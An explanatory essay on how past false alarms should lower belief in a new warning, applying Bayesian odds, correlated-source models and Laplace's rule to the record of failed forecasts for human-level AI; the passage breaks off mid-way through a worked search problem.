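# How much a history of false alarms should lower credence in the next warning

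## What a false alarm can and cannot show

A false alarm is a warning of an event that does not happen in the place or period named. Weather services, hospital monitors and earthquake sensors produce many false alarms, and so do people who forecast by argument. Since the 1950s, for example, researchers have predicted dates for human-level artificial intelligence (AI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. Human-level AI did not arrive by any of the predicted dates that have already passed.

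New forecasts keep appearing, often from different people using different methods. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported for the news site Defense One that experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as next year. People who know the history can reply that such forecasts have failed before. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), a website with "boys who cried AI" in its address, lists examples going back to 1958. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied old AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asked more neutrally whether people today should adjust their own views to correct for patterns in earlier predictions.

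That question concerns what a listener ought to believe. How listeners actually respond to repeated false alarms is a separate, unsettled question. *Socio-meteorology* (2021), a paper on flood warnings, describes the existence of a cry-wolf effect (a fall in trust or response caused by earlier false alarms) as still debatable. Settling that debate would not show what listeners ought to believe. If people evacuate as readily after ten false alarms as after none, an observer cannot tell from their behavior alone whether they are reasoning well or failing to learn. Judging them requires a standard for what they should have believed, which probability theory supplies.

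### Two ways to count false alarms

Credence is the probability a person assigns to a claim, and Bayes' rule describes how credence should change when evidence comes in. For warnings the rule is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a horse with odds of 7 to 5 of winning has a 7 in 12 chance. In the form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) calls the odds ratio rule, the calculation is one multiplication:

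odds after the warning = odds before the warning × likelihood ratio

The odds before the warning come from the event's base rate, which is its probability before anyone considers the warning. The likelihood ratio is the probability of getting this warning if the event is coming, divided by the probability of getting it if the event is not coming. A ratio above 1 raises credence, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged.

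In an invented example, a dangerous event happens on 1% of days. A warning system catches 90% of these events but also goes off on 5% of the days without one. Over 10,000 days, the counts are as follows.

| | Event | No event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| No warning | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

A warning raises the probability of the event from 1% to about 15%, even though 495 of the 585 warnings, or about 85%, are false. The likelihood ratio is 90% divided by 5%, or 18, so a warning raises the odds from 1:99 to 18:99. On a day without a warning, the probability drops to roughly 0.1%. A resident who remembered only the warnings would think poorly of the system, because most of them are false. This happens because quiet days outnumber dangerous ones by 99 to 1, so false alarms on even a small share of quiet days far outnumber the hits.

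Forecasters have separate names for the two percentages. In the National Weather Service's *Glossary of Forecast Verification Metrics*, the false alarm ratio is false alarms divided by all warnings issued (here 85%), while the false alarm rate is false alarms divided by all occasions on which no event occurred (here 5%). Only the false alarm rate goes into the likelihood ratio. If the event became ten times rarer and the system stayed the same, the false alarm ratio would rise to about 98%, but a warning would still multiply the odds of the event by 18.

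Specialists confuse the terms as well. *False alarms and close calls*, a paper on American tornado warnings, gave a "false alarm rate" of 0.76 for 2003. Read literally, this would mean that forecasters issued warnings on three quarters of the occasions when no tornado came. The paper's *Corrigendum* (2009) acknowledged that the figure is a ratio and reported that 10 of 26 journal articles checked had used the two terms inconsistently.

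A real record behaves much like the invented one. In 1884 the American meteorologist John Finley published a set of tornado forecasts, and CAWCR's *Finley Tornados*, a page from an Australian weather research center, gives the counts. Finley forecast a tornado 100 times and was wrong 72 times. Another 23 tornadoes came without a forecast, and on 2,680 occasions Finley correctly forecast none. A critic pointed out that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been right 98.2% of the time, compared with 96.6% for Finley, which is a fair objection to using accuracy as a score. Finley's tornado forecasts were still informative, because tornadoes struck on only 1.8% of all occasions but on 28% of those when he forecast one. The likelihood ratio was about 21, so a farmer who dismissed the forecasts because most of them failed would have ignored useful information.

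The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions collects forecasts that failed and forecasts still open, which fills in one of the table's four inner cells. A likelihood ratio also needs the other three, which include cases where people expected too little. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts and found that most forecasters had expected AI to advance more slowly than it did.

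False alarm ratios are also hard to interpret for events that can happen only once. Every predicted date for the first human-level AI that passes before such an AI exists is a false alarm, so the ratio stays at 100% until one arrives, however good or bad the forecasters are. These failures do count against people who were confident of those dates, but the 100% figure by itself adds no further evidence.

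### How far distrust can lower credence

If a warner would give the same warning whether or not the event was coming, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the warning leaves the odds unchanged. A listener who works this out should ignore the warner, which returns credence to the base rate but no lower. This base-rate floor is the main limit on how far a record of false alarms can lower credence.

In *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks*, the philosophers Bovens and Hartmann model sources that are less than fully reliable, including "randomizers," which flip a coin to decide whether to affirm or deny a claim. Reports from randomizers leave the listener's confidence unchanged, and only reports from sources worse than randomizers reduce it. Similarly, according to *Modelling Competing Legal Arguments using Bayesian Model Comparison and Averaging* (2019), testimony from a discredited witness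 should have little or no effect on belief in the hypothesis, rather than count in favor of the opposite.

A warning counts as evidence against an event only if warnings are more likely when the event is not coming than when it is. This could be true of a flood siren whose power line usually fails in heavy rain, so that it sounds before only 10% of floods, while faulty wiring sets it off on 20% of dry days. Its likelihood ratio is one half, so hearing it should make a flood seem about half as probable. Someone who treats a new warning as a reason for extra calm needs to explain why warnings would be more likely when no event is coming, and a long list of false alarms does not explain that.

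A forecaster whose predicted date keeps moving is closer to the coin-flipper. *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, 2026) compares two of Musk's forecasts. In April 2024 Musk expected AI smarter than any one human "probably around the end of next year," and in August 2026 he again gave the end of next year, this time for superhuman performance at anything digital. Two forecasts are too few to establish that Musk would say the same in any year. If he would, hearing his forecast should not change one's credence.

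False alarms can still lower credence a lot when the listener initially trusted the warner. Scott Alexander gives an example in *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten. A pundit called Penny Panic puts the chance that an election victory leads to dictatorship at 90%. The listener's own estimate is 0.00001%, but the listener considers Penny equally likely to be right and so settles on 45%. Three terms of office then pass without a dictatorship. If Penny were right, the chance of this would have been one in a thousand, so the listener's credence should fall from 45% to 0.09%. Further terms without a dictatorship would bring it closer to the listener's original estimate, but not below it.

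How fast trust should fall depends on how confident the warner was. If Penny had said 2%, three quiet terms would have been almost exactly what Penny's own view predicted, and the listener would have learned almost nothing from them. In *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf* (Spartz, 2022), villagers call the boy an alarmist because he gave a 5% chance of a wolf and there was none, which should happen with 19 in 20 such forecasts.

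The floor can rise or fall. A listener who is unsure how common an event is should lean toward thinking it rare as years pass without one, whether or not anyone warned of it. But other risks grow while nothing happens. In another of the Astral Codex Ten examples, a doctor says that 100 mg of an untested drug might not be safe, then says the same of 250 mg and 500 mg. The patient takes each dose unharmed, decides that the doctor is a fraud, and dies after taking 1,000 mg. If a pundit wrongly announces that an elderly ruler is about to die, the listener should go back to the actuarial table, which will give a higher risk of death next year.

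Alexander groups AI with the drug and the elderly ruler because he thinks it must become powerful at some level of technological advance. That is plausible, but while someone in tornado country can look up how often tornadoes come, there is no such frequency for human-level AI. A person's starting estimate may rest partly on the forecasts now in doubt, in which case discrediting them would lower that estimate too. Evidence other than the warnings still sets a floor, but reasonable people will disagree about where it is.

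### When to act on a warning that is probably false

A warning can deserve action even if it will probably turn out false. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, explain why with what meteorologists call the cost–loss problem. Protective action costs an amount C whether or not the event comes. Doing nothing costs L if the event comes and nothing otherwise. With a probability p of the event, doing nothing costs p × L on average, so acting is cheaper whenever p is greater than C divided by L. (This assumes that acting prevents the whole loss.)

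In Aesop's fable, answering an alarm might cost six villagers an hour's work each, or $60 at $10 an hour, to protect three sheep worth $200 each, or $600 in total. The boy should then raise the alarm whenever the chance of a wolf exceeds $60/$600, or 10%. If his estimates are sound, as many as 90% of his alarms could be false.

The invented warning system from earlier meets this threshold. A warning there means a 15% chance of the event, so villagers with these costs should respond to every warning, even though about 85% of their trips will be wasted. Over 10,000 days, they would spend $35,100 answering 585 warnings and save $54,000 worth of sheep. Without the system, they would face a 1% chance of the event each day and should stay at work.

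Better instruments do not always remove the need for false alarms. Minson, Baltay and colleagues (2019), in *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy*, simulated an ideal system that knows an earthquake's final size and location the moment it begins. Shaking at any one spot still varies by about a factor of two around the best estimate. When the system sent an alert only if it expected shaking at or above a high damage threshold, 63% of the outcomes were missed alerts and 25% were correct alerts, excluding the occasions when it was rightly silent. For users who can tolerate false alerts, they found that the best overall results came from alerting at expected shaking well below the damaging level, which produces many unnecessary alerts and few misses.

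People may not tolerate false alarms, which is a problem for whoever issues the warnings. Roulston and Smith distinguish prescriptive models of how users should respond from descriptive models of how they do. One simple descriptive model assumes that every forecast probability is equally common and that compliance rises in step with the threshold, the probability at which a warning is issued. For a cheap precaution against a large loss, the best threshold then jumps from near zero to about 58%, close to the 60% that Britain's Met Office used for its early warnings of severe weather. A service with such a high threshold keeps its audience, but the absence of a warning becomes less reassuring, because the danger may still have an even chance of occurring. None of this changes what a listener should believe on hearing a given warning.

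In the fable, the villagers stop responding after two or three false cries. Whether they were wrong to do so depends on how many days passed without a cry, which the story leaves out. Suppose the boy gave three false alarms in sixty wolfless days and would certainly have shouted at a real wolf. The false alarm rate is then 5% and the likelihood ratio is 20. If a wolf comes on 1% of days, each cry means about a 17% chance of a wolf, so the villagers should still run even though the boy has lied before. If he instead shouted every day, a cry would leave the chance at 1%, and staying at work would be defensible even though the wolf eventually came. In either case, the villagers had no reason to think the flock was safer than on an ordinary day. They also had only the boy's record to judge by, with no tracks or second lookout, so they were worse placed than someone who can examine the reasons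 behind a warning.

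## The record of failed dates for human-level AI

The record of failed AI forecasts, often cited as evidence that current forecasts are probably too optimistic, is smaller and more mixed than its reputation. For his 2016 review, *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, Muehlhauser tracked down the original sources of many old predictions. Some famous forecasts concerned chess or computer hardware rather than human-level AI, one may be a journalist's invention, and several were for dates that have not yet arrived.

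The earliest forecasts in the table below come from *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), a lecture by two founders of AI research. Other forecasts come from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) by the mathematician I. J. Good, a *Life* magazine article (1970) in which the journalist Brad Darrach quoted the AI researcher Marvin Minsky, and *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) by the mathematician Vernor Vinge. The inventor Ray Kurzweil's forecast for 2029 appears in *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012), and his forecast for 2045 appears in an archived Wikipedia article, *Technological singularity*. A failed date is one that passed without the predicted event, though the event may still happen later.

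| Forecaster | Claim | Due | Grounds | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1957 lecture | A computer will be chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics value | 1967 | Early programs and the speed of research | Failed dates; chess and theorems came later |
| Simon, 1960 | Machines will be capable of any work a man can do | 1980 | Progress in automated problem solving | Failed date |
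| Good, 1965 | A machine far beyond any human intellect is "more probable than not" | End of 2000 | A theory of how the brain stores meaning | Failed date, at odds only somewhat better than even |
| Minsky, 1967 | The problem of creating AI will be "substantially solved" | "Within a generation," so roughly the 1990s | Programs that played games, did mathematics and handled some English | Failed date |
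| Minsky, as quoted in 1970 | A machine with average human intelligence | 1973–1978 | None given | Failed date, but Minsky denied the quotation |
| Moravec, 1988, as Vinge reported it | Computer hardware will match the brain | About 2002–2032 | Growth in computing power | Still open, and only about hardware |
| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005–2030 | Growth in computing power | Still open |
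| Kurzweil | A computer will pass the Turing test, by passing for a person in conversation | 2029 | Growth in computing power | Not yet due |
| Kurzweil | The "singularity," with superhuman AI | About 2045 | Growth in computing power | Not yet due |

### What the forecasters claimed

Simon and Newell expected machines to handle every kind of problem that people do "in a visible future," but they gave no date for this. Their ten-year forecasts were for particular achievements. Besides the three in the table, they expected most psychological theories to take the form of computer programs or statements about such programs.

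The blog post *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (Conversable Economist, 2020) reprints the evidence they offered. They and a colleague had written a program that proved theorems. Other programs could tell an O from an A, play checkers fairly well, design small electric motors, and compose music using Palestrina's counterpoint. Simon, who delivered the lecture, warned that successful examples were "still very few."

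Simon's later sentence about "any work that a man can do" is harder to interpret. The American Heritage magazine article *myth artificial intelligence* (2001) gives the prediction's deadline as 1985, but Muehlhauser traces the sentence to 1960, which makes the deadline 1980. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep their greatest comparative advantage in some manual work, some open-ended problem solving, and services that depend on face-to-face contact. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, treats Simon's essay as a vision of a machine-aided economy. Muehlhauser doubts that Simon was describing human-level AI.

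This context softens the forecast but doesn't make it correct. Comparative advantage depends on what each side does relatively well, so people could keep one even if machines were able to do every job. Taken literally, the claim about what machines would be capable of was false in both 1980 and 1985.

Good was more careful about uncertainty but kept changing the date. In 1962 he guessed 1978. In 1965 he said only that an ultraintelligent machine was more likely than not to arrive within the twentieth century. By 1970 he expected one around 1994, give or take ten years, which was sixteen years later than his 1962 guess.

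The *Life* quotation is the most extreme forecast in the table and the least reliable. According to Darrach, Minsky said that a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" would exist in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it and wrote a rebuttal. Darrach's article misspelled the name of its robot subject, called Alan Turing "Ronald," and said the robot could roam the moon for months, when it could barely manage a straight corridor. A researcher who had shown Darrach around said that many of the article's direct quotes were imaginary or out of context.

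Minsky later recalled believing that an intelligent system might take anywhere from four to four hundred years. Muehlhauser could find no record of Minsky endorsing that range before 1981, so the recollection is not solid evidence of what he thought in 1970 either. The 1967 forecast, which Minsky published himself, is better evidence of his optimism.

Vinge knew about the earlier failures and cited a complaint that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like his for thirty years. To avoid the same vagueness, he wrote, "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." Vinge (2010) stood by those dates in notes for a later talk. In the original paper he also wrote "within thirty years," which ran out in 2023, but the 2005 to 2030 window is more exact and remains open. His prediction also covers more than AI, since he thought superhuman intelligence might come from computer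 networks, from close links between people and computers, or from biology.

### How far ahead forecasters looked

Famous examples may be unrepresentative, because people repeat the most embarrassing ones. Armstrong and Sotala used a collection of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, which two researchers had assembled by searching the literature. Ninety-five of the predictions gave a date for human-level AI.

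Armstrong reduced each of the 95 forecasts to a single year. He took the midpoint of a range, the year the forecaster gave a 50% chance, or the median answer from a group. If a forecaster gave a date only for a weaker or a superhuman AI, Armstrong used that date unchanged. These rules make forecasts comparable but discard some of what forecasters said. Good's "1994, give or take ten years" becomes 1994, and a survey of dozens of people counts the same as one person's remark.

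The predicted years often differed by fifty years or so, but the time between a forecast and its predicted arrival date was more regular. Of the forecasts by people Armstrong and Sotala considered experts, 21 of 62 (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of 33 (39%) of the others. The 15 forecasts that had already failed showed a similar pattern. There was little support for a rival theory, that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of 55 forecasts put AI's arrival within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

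A spreadsheet error led Armstrong and Sotala to conclude that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from non-experts'. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains the error, which Armstrong and Sotala both acknowledge. They had read one column as recording whether each person was an expert, but it recorded how the person had reached the prediction. An expert who gave reasons could therefore be counted as a non-expert, and a non-expert who relied on expert opinion could be counted as an expert. Darrach, the *Life* journalist, was in the expert group, while Good, Kurzweil and Moravec each appeared in both groups.

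Armstrong then regrouped the forecasts by type of forecaster. "AGI researchers" here are people who work specifically on artificial general intelligence, another name for human-level AI.

| Group | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups now look different, although Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse." People who worked on human-level AI expected it soonest. They may have known more, or chosen the work because they were already optimistic, and these percentages fit either explanation.

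The clustering remains after the correction, but it is weaker. If forecasters in every decade tend to say "about twenty years," their dates reflect habit more than anything about AI. But nearly two thirds of the forecasts lie outside the 10-to-25-year band, and Armstrong and Sotala described the cluster among supposed experts as weak evidence. The resemblance to past failures is also less damning than it looks, because a forecast could be among the 15 failures only if its date had passed by 2012, which excluded most long-range forecasts.

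### Caution in the same period

Muehlhauser places the peak of optimism between 1956 and 1973. He found that few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility after that, partly because the early failures had made them cautious. The collection that Armstrong and Sotala used contains only three individual forecasts of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992. Two were by Moravec, and all three extrapolated trends in computing power.

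This gap is surprising because AI boomed commercially in the 1980s. The excitement was mostly about expert systems, programs that applied specialists' knowledge to narrow tasks. One of them configured computer orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation and was saving it an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. Muehlhauser judges, on mixed evidence, that few people expected such systems to lead to human-level AI in the medium term. At a panel in 1984, senior researchers who were worried about inflated expectations introduced the term "AI winter" for the collapse they feared would follow. Counting the boom as another failed forecast of human-level AI would confuse hype about expert systems with hype about human-level AI.

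The collected forecasts also come mostly from a narrow set of people. Of 65 individual forecasts that Muehlhauser classified, about 70% came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists who emerged in the 1990s, or one blogger's interviews in 2011 and 2012. A search of other social circles might have found different dates.

The best evidence against uniform early optimism is a poll that the British AI researcher Donald Michie reported in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973). It asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence when computers would show adult human intelligence. In the version of the results that Muehlhauser gives, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said in 20 to 50 years, and 42% said in more than 50. (The figures exceed 100% because of rounding.)

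Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, points out that the poll's median answer, 50 years, was longer than in almost all later surveys, which typically gave 30 to 40 years. Grace counted 63 respondents to the poll, but only eleven other predictions from before 1980 in the collection that Armstrong and Sotala used. Those eleven were public statements, which tend to be more optimistic than privately held views.

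In 2015, Grace wrote that almost three quarters of the poll's answers had not yet proved wrong. The 50-year deadline passed in 2022, so nearly three in five have now proved wrong. Respondents seem to have had only five options, so someone expecting AI in 35 years may have rounded up to 50. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* adds that Michie described little of the method and that it is unclear whether he ran the poll himself.

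Some prominent scientists were skeptical even earlier. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, attended the 1956 Dartmouth workshop where AI research took shape. In 1961 he said that pattern recognition and translation might require a different type of computer from any that existed. At the same 1961 event, the AI pioneer John McCarthy told John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, that Pierce's general picture of computing was almost completely false. Pierce replied that he was "not at all converted." The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published a longer critique in 1965, which Muehlhauser considers largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons.

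Muehlhauser guesses that he might have shared the early optimism if he had studied the question for less than 15 hours, mostly with optimists, but that more than 40 hours would probably have brought him closer to the views of Shannon and Pierce. He acknowledges that he made this guess knowing what happened later. Still, anyone who asked widely in the 1960s would have found that informed people disagreed.

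### Mistakes the early forecasters shared

The early optimists tended to treat success on small problems as a first step toward success on large ones. A 1982 *Fortune* article that Muehlhauser quotes called this the "first-step fallacy." Simon and Newell's list of programs and Minsky's 1967 list both encourage it by moving from games and mathematics to nearly all of the intellect.

The next step was often difficult because of the combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possibilities a program has to search grows much faster than the problem itself. Michie's article gives figures from DENDRAL, a program that worked out the structure of molecules. One compound with nine carbon atoms had 405 possible structures, while another with twenty had more than 14 million. DENDRAL used stored knowledge of chemistry to rule most of them out, and it outperformed postdoctoral chemists on certain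 compounds. But that knowledge would not have helped it with tasks outside chemistry, such as translating a letter or crossing a room.

Researchers also judged how hard a task would be for a machine by how hard people find it. Many in the 1950s and 1960s thought that understanding great chess would mean understanding the core of human thought. Michie explained why this was misleading. People find chess difficult and can see that masters are better at it, but everyone has practiced moving around and handling objects since infancy. "Every man is a Grandmaster at these tasks," he wrote, so nobody notices the skill involved.

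He compared the Apollo guidance computer with a robot sent to the tobacconist. The Apollo computer could get a spacecraft to the moon and back because simple equations described everything it had to handle. The robot would have a harder job because the stairs might be blocked, the door might be locked, and the weather might change.

Some optimists also underestimated how much computing power they would need. In 1961 Minsky doubted that an IBM 704 with a larger memory could match human intelligence in fairly broad areas, but he thought it possible. A smartphone from 2015 is about 2.9 million times as fast as that machine.

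Not every early forecaster made all these mistakes. In 1960, Simon listed handling rough, irregular surroundings among the work that would suit people best, so he did not assume that manual jobs would be the easiest to automate. Good reversed the chess argument in 1962, writing that the main problem was to match the latent intelligence of a small lizard, which cannot play checkers. He reasoned that evolution had needed billions of years to get that far and only a million more to produce people. After the lizard, he thought, a human baby would be mostly a matter of expense. Good still guessed 1978, so a forecaster who avoids a known mistake may still be far too early for other reasons.

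Moravec, Vinge and Kurzweil based their predictions on the long, steady growth of computing power, so they did not need to assume that a checkers program was a small version of a mind. Armstrong and Sotala objected that such arguments often leave out a step. Engineers can predict the results of sustained hard work fairly well, but if human-level AI also needs new ideas, we cannot tell from faster computers when those ideas will come. They pointed out that mathematicians seldom predict when someone will solve a major problem.

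Vinge partly anticipated the objection. He expected the software to involve "lots of false starts", so he thought self-aware machines would arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. But estimates of the brain's power varied widely. At a 1992 workshop, some participants put the largest computers within a factor of a thousand of the brain, while others thought the gap might be as large as a factor of ten billion. By 2010 Vinge thought the hardware side of Moravec's picture was on track.

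The failed forecasts of the 1960s count most directly against forecasts that generalize from a few impressive programs. They count against forecasts based on hardware or newer kinds of reasoning only to the extent that those forecasts share the same mistakes.

### Forecasts that came true late

A prediction can miss its date and still come true. In 1997, thirty years after Simon and Newell's deadline, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. They were right that a computer would become the best chess player. The belief that success at chess would lead machines to the rest of human thought was wrong regardless of timing. More than two decades after Deep Blue's victory, the blog Conversable Economist still described a considerable gap between machines and the full range of human problem solving.

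The theorem forecast has also come true. In October 2026 OpenAI announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. The announcement came almost 59 years after the forecast's deadline. By a looser standard of what makes a theorem important, computers had met the forecast by the end of the 1990s. They had also met the music forecast by then, if one accepts the judgment of generous critics. The psychology forecast has fared worst, since most theories in psychology are still not computer programs.

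Minsky's 1967 forecast belongs in a different group from the chess forecast because the event he described has not happened. His date was wrong, but people may still substantially solve the problem of creating AI one day. The chess forecast was also in this group in 1990, 23 years after its deadline and seven years before it came true.

Skeptics also made claims both with and without a time limit. In 1961 the librarian Mortimer Taube argued that computers could never translate because translation needs an intuition they cannot have. An American advisory committee reported in 1966 that nobody had achieved machine translation of general scientific text and that none was "in immediate prospect." The committee was right about the years that followed, but computers have since refuted Taube's claim by translating scientific text.

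## How to count failures by other forecasters

Most people who forecast human-level AI today have never predicted a date that turned out to be wrong. How much the failures of earlier forecasters should count against them depends on what the two groups have in common. A small model makes this easier to work out. Its numbers are invented, so they show only the direction and rough size of each consideration's effect.

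### Ten failures by one forecaster

Suppose a single forecaster names dates for one event after another, and each date has the same chance p of proving right. A listener who knows nothing about the forecaster might treat every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely (a uniform prior). The listener would then give the first date a 1/2 chance of proving right.

Each failure makes high values of p less plausible. A forecaster with p = 0.5 would have about one chance in a thousand of missing ten times in a row, while a forecaster with p = 0.05 would have about a 60% chance. Averaging over all values of p, weighted by how well they fit the record, gives Laplace's rule of succession. After n failures and no successes, the expected chance of success next time is 1/(n + 2). After ten failures it is 1/12, or about 8%. This is the same as adding one right and one wrong forecast to the record and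 taking the share that were right.

How much a run of failures should lower credence depends on the starting probability as well as on the number of failures. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson 2021), a report for Open Philanthropy, gives the example of a traveler who has had ten dry days in an unfamiliar country. If the traveler initially put the chance of rain on any given day at 1/2, the chance of rain tomorrow falls to 1/12, but if the traveler began at 1/50, it falls only to 1/60. Few listeners would start by giving even odds to someone who names a date for a major invention, so much of the drop from 50% to 8% corrects a starting probability that was too generous.

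The 8% is also a probability about when human-level AI will arrive, not whether it will. A forecast of human-level AI in 2045 would be wrong if it arrived in 2032 or in 2110. All the failed dates so far were too early, but no date can be shown to be too late until human-level AI exists. Distrust of a date is therefore a reason to spread credence over more years in both directions. Moving all of it later needs a further argument.

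### Failures with a common cause

Laplace's rule treats each failure as a separate trial. But suppose ten forecasters read the same optimistic article and each announced a date based on it. If the article is wrong, all ten will probably fail, and a listener who has seen the first failure will learn very little from the tenth.

In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) studied how much information is lost when sources have correlated errors. They modeled sources that each estimate some quantity, with special attention to normally distributed (bell-curve) errors. They found that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and that the value of each additional source can fall very quickly.

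When all n sources are equally accurate and every pair has the same correlation r, the smaller number is easy to derive. Averaging m independent estimates divides the variance, or average squared error, by m. Averaging n correlated estimates multiplies it by (1 + (n − 1)r)/n. Setting the two results equal and solving for m gives the effective number of failures, meaning the number of independent failures that would carry as much information as the correlated ones:

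effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Ten failures count as ten if their correlation r is 0 and as one if r is 1. If r is 0.5, they count as 10/5.5, or about 1.8. With the same correlation, a hundred failures count as 1.98, and no number of them can count as more than two. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) gives the same limit, 1/r, for the information in a large group of equally correlated experts. The algebra in *Dealing with Expert Bias in Collective Decision-Making* (2021) shows where the limit comes from. As the group grows, averaging shrinks the experts' individual errors, but the error due to their correlation stays constant.

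Putting 1.8 failures into Laplace's rule gives 1/(1.8 + 2), or about 26%, instead of 8%. This is an approximation, because the effective number comes from a model of errors in estimating a quantity, whereas a date here is either right or wrong, and because Laplace's rule is meant for whole numbers of failures.

Exact calculations with a correlation of 0.5 give answers on either side of 26%. If there is a 50% chance that the ten dates are all right or all wrong together and a 50% chance that they are independent, the answer is 29%. If the ten forecasters instead share a success rate that varies widely from one such group to another, it is 23%. This error of three percentage points hardly matters, because nobody can measure the correlation among AI forecasters with any precision.

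*Combining Combined Forecasts* (2024), which uses the same kind of error model, mentions that forecasts can be correlated because experts share sources of information, use similar methods, or see some of their colleagues' forecasts before giving their own. Moravec, Vinge and Kurzweil all extrapolated computing power, and Vinge cited Moravec, so if all their dates pass without human-level AI, they will count as fewer than three independent failures.

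Forecasts of the same event also succeed or fail together, even if the forecasters have never heard of one another. If ten people predict human-level AI by 2000, all ten are right or all ten are wrong. If they name different deadlines, the failure of "by 2000" guarantees the failure of "by 1980" and "by 1970." Ten failed AI dates therefore reflect one thing not happening over a single stretch of history, unlike a weather forecaster's misses on ten separate days. The 8% figure is calculated as if the AI failures were just as separate, so it exaggerates what they show.

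### A forecaster with no record

Now suppose an eleventh forecaster appears, with no record at all. Let s be the probability that the newcomer shares the old source of error, which could be a mistaken assumption, a method or an incentive. If the newcomer shares it, the old record applies in full, and after ten independent failures the expected chance is 1/12. If not, the newcomer starts afresh at 1/2. A listener who does not know which is true should average the two:

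expected chance = s × 1/12 + (1 − s) × 1/2

The chance is 50% if s is 0, 29% if s is 0.5, and 8% if s is 1. When the old failures are correlated, Laplace's rule uses their effective number instead of ten, which changes the chances.

| Correlation among the old forecasters | Effective number of failures | s = 0 | s = 0.5 | s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 50% | 29% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 50% | 38% | 26% |
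| 1 | 1 | 50% | 42% | 33% |

When the old forecasters are more correlated with each other, their failures count as fewer independent failures, so the newcomer's chances improve down the last two columns. The newcomer's chances fall from left to right because correlation between the newcomer and the old forecasters makes those failures relevant.

Someone defending a new forecast might say that the old failures were one mistake repeated ten times, and a critic might reply that the new forecast makes the same mistake. Both could be right. A listener who fully accepted both claims would be at the bottom right of the table, at 33%, which is much less damning than the 8% the critic may have had in mind.

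The model overestimates newcomers who avoid the old error. It puts them back at 50% no matter how many others have failed, even though ten failures by ten unrelated methods are evidence about whether any method can succeed. Hierarchical models correct this by giving each method its own success rate and treating all the rates as drawn from a common population, whose characteristics are uncertain. A failure by one method then lowers the estimate for the others, but by less than it lowers the estimate for that method. Statisticians call this partial pooling. In the simpler model, setting s to 1 amounts to complete pooling, with one success rate for everybody, and setting it to 0 amounts to no pooling.

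In an invented example, a sound method gives the right date half the time and an unsound method never does. 80% of methods are sound in a field where dates are forecastable, but only 10% are in a field where they aren't. A listener who thinks the two kinds of field are equally likely should give a new method's first date a 22.5% chance of being right.

- If one old method has failed ten times, the chance for a new method falls to about 11%. The listener gives up on the old method almost completely but only becomes more doubtful about the field.
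- If ten different methods have failed once each, the chance falls to about 5%. In a forecastable field, a run of failures like that would happen less than 1% of the time.

The number of failures is the same in both cases, but the varied record should lower credence in the newcomer's forecast more. A long list of failed AI dates is less varied than its length suggests, because most of the forecasts Muehlhauser classified came from a few narrow sources. The record therefore counts less against someone with a different method. But some sources of error, such as the lack of any good measure of how much research remains, could affect forecasters with very different methods, so a new method alone does not bring s close to zero.

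### Searching an empty desk

So far the failures have served as evidence about forecasters. The years without human-level AI are also evidence about AI, and would be even if nobody had ever made a forecast. *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) studies a problem with the same structure. There is an 80% chance that an assistant put a letter in a desk, and if so, it is equally likely to be in any of the desk's eight drawers. Someone opens four drawers and finds nothing. How likely is it now that the letter is in the desk, and how likely is it to be in the fifth drawer?

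One student found a simple way to solve this, which was to imagine ten equally likely places, eight of them drawers and two of them elsewhere. After four empty drawers, six places remain, and four of those are in the desk. The chance that the letter is in the desk has fallen from 80% to 4/6, or 67%. But the chance that it is in the next drawer has risen from 1/10 to 1/6, or from 10% to 17%. After seven empty drawers both chances are 1/3. In general, with n drawers and a starting probability L that the letter is in the desk, i empty drawers leave these chances:

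letter somewhere in the desk = L × (n − i) / (n − i × L)

letter in the next drawer = L / (n − i × L)

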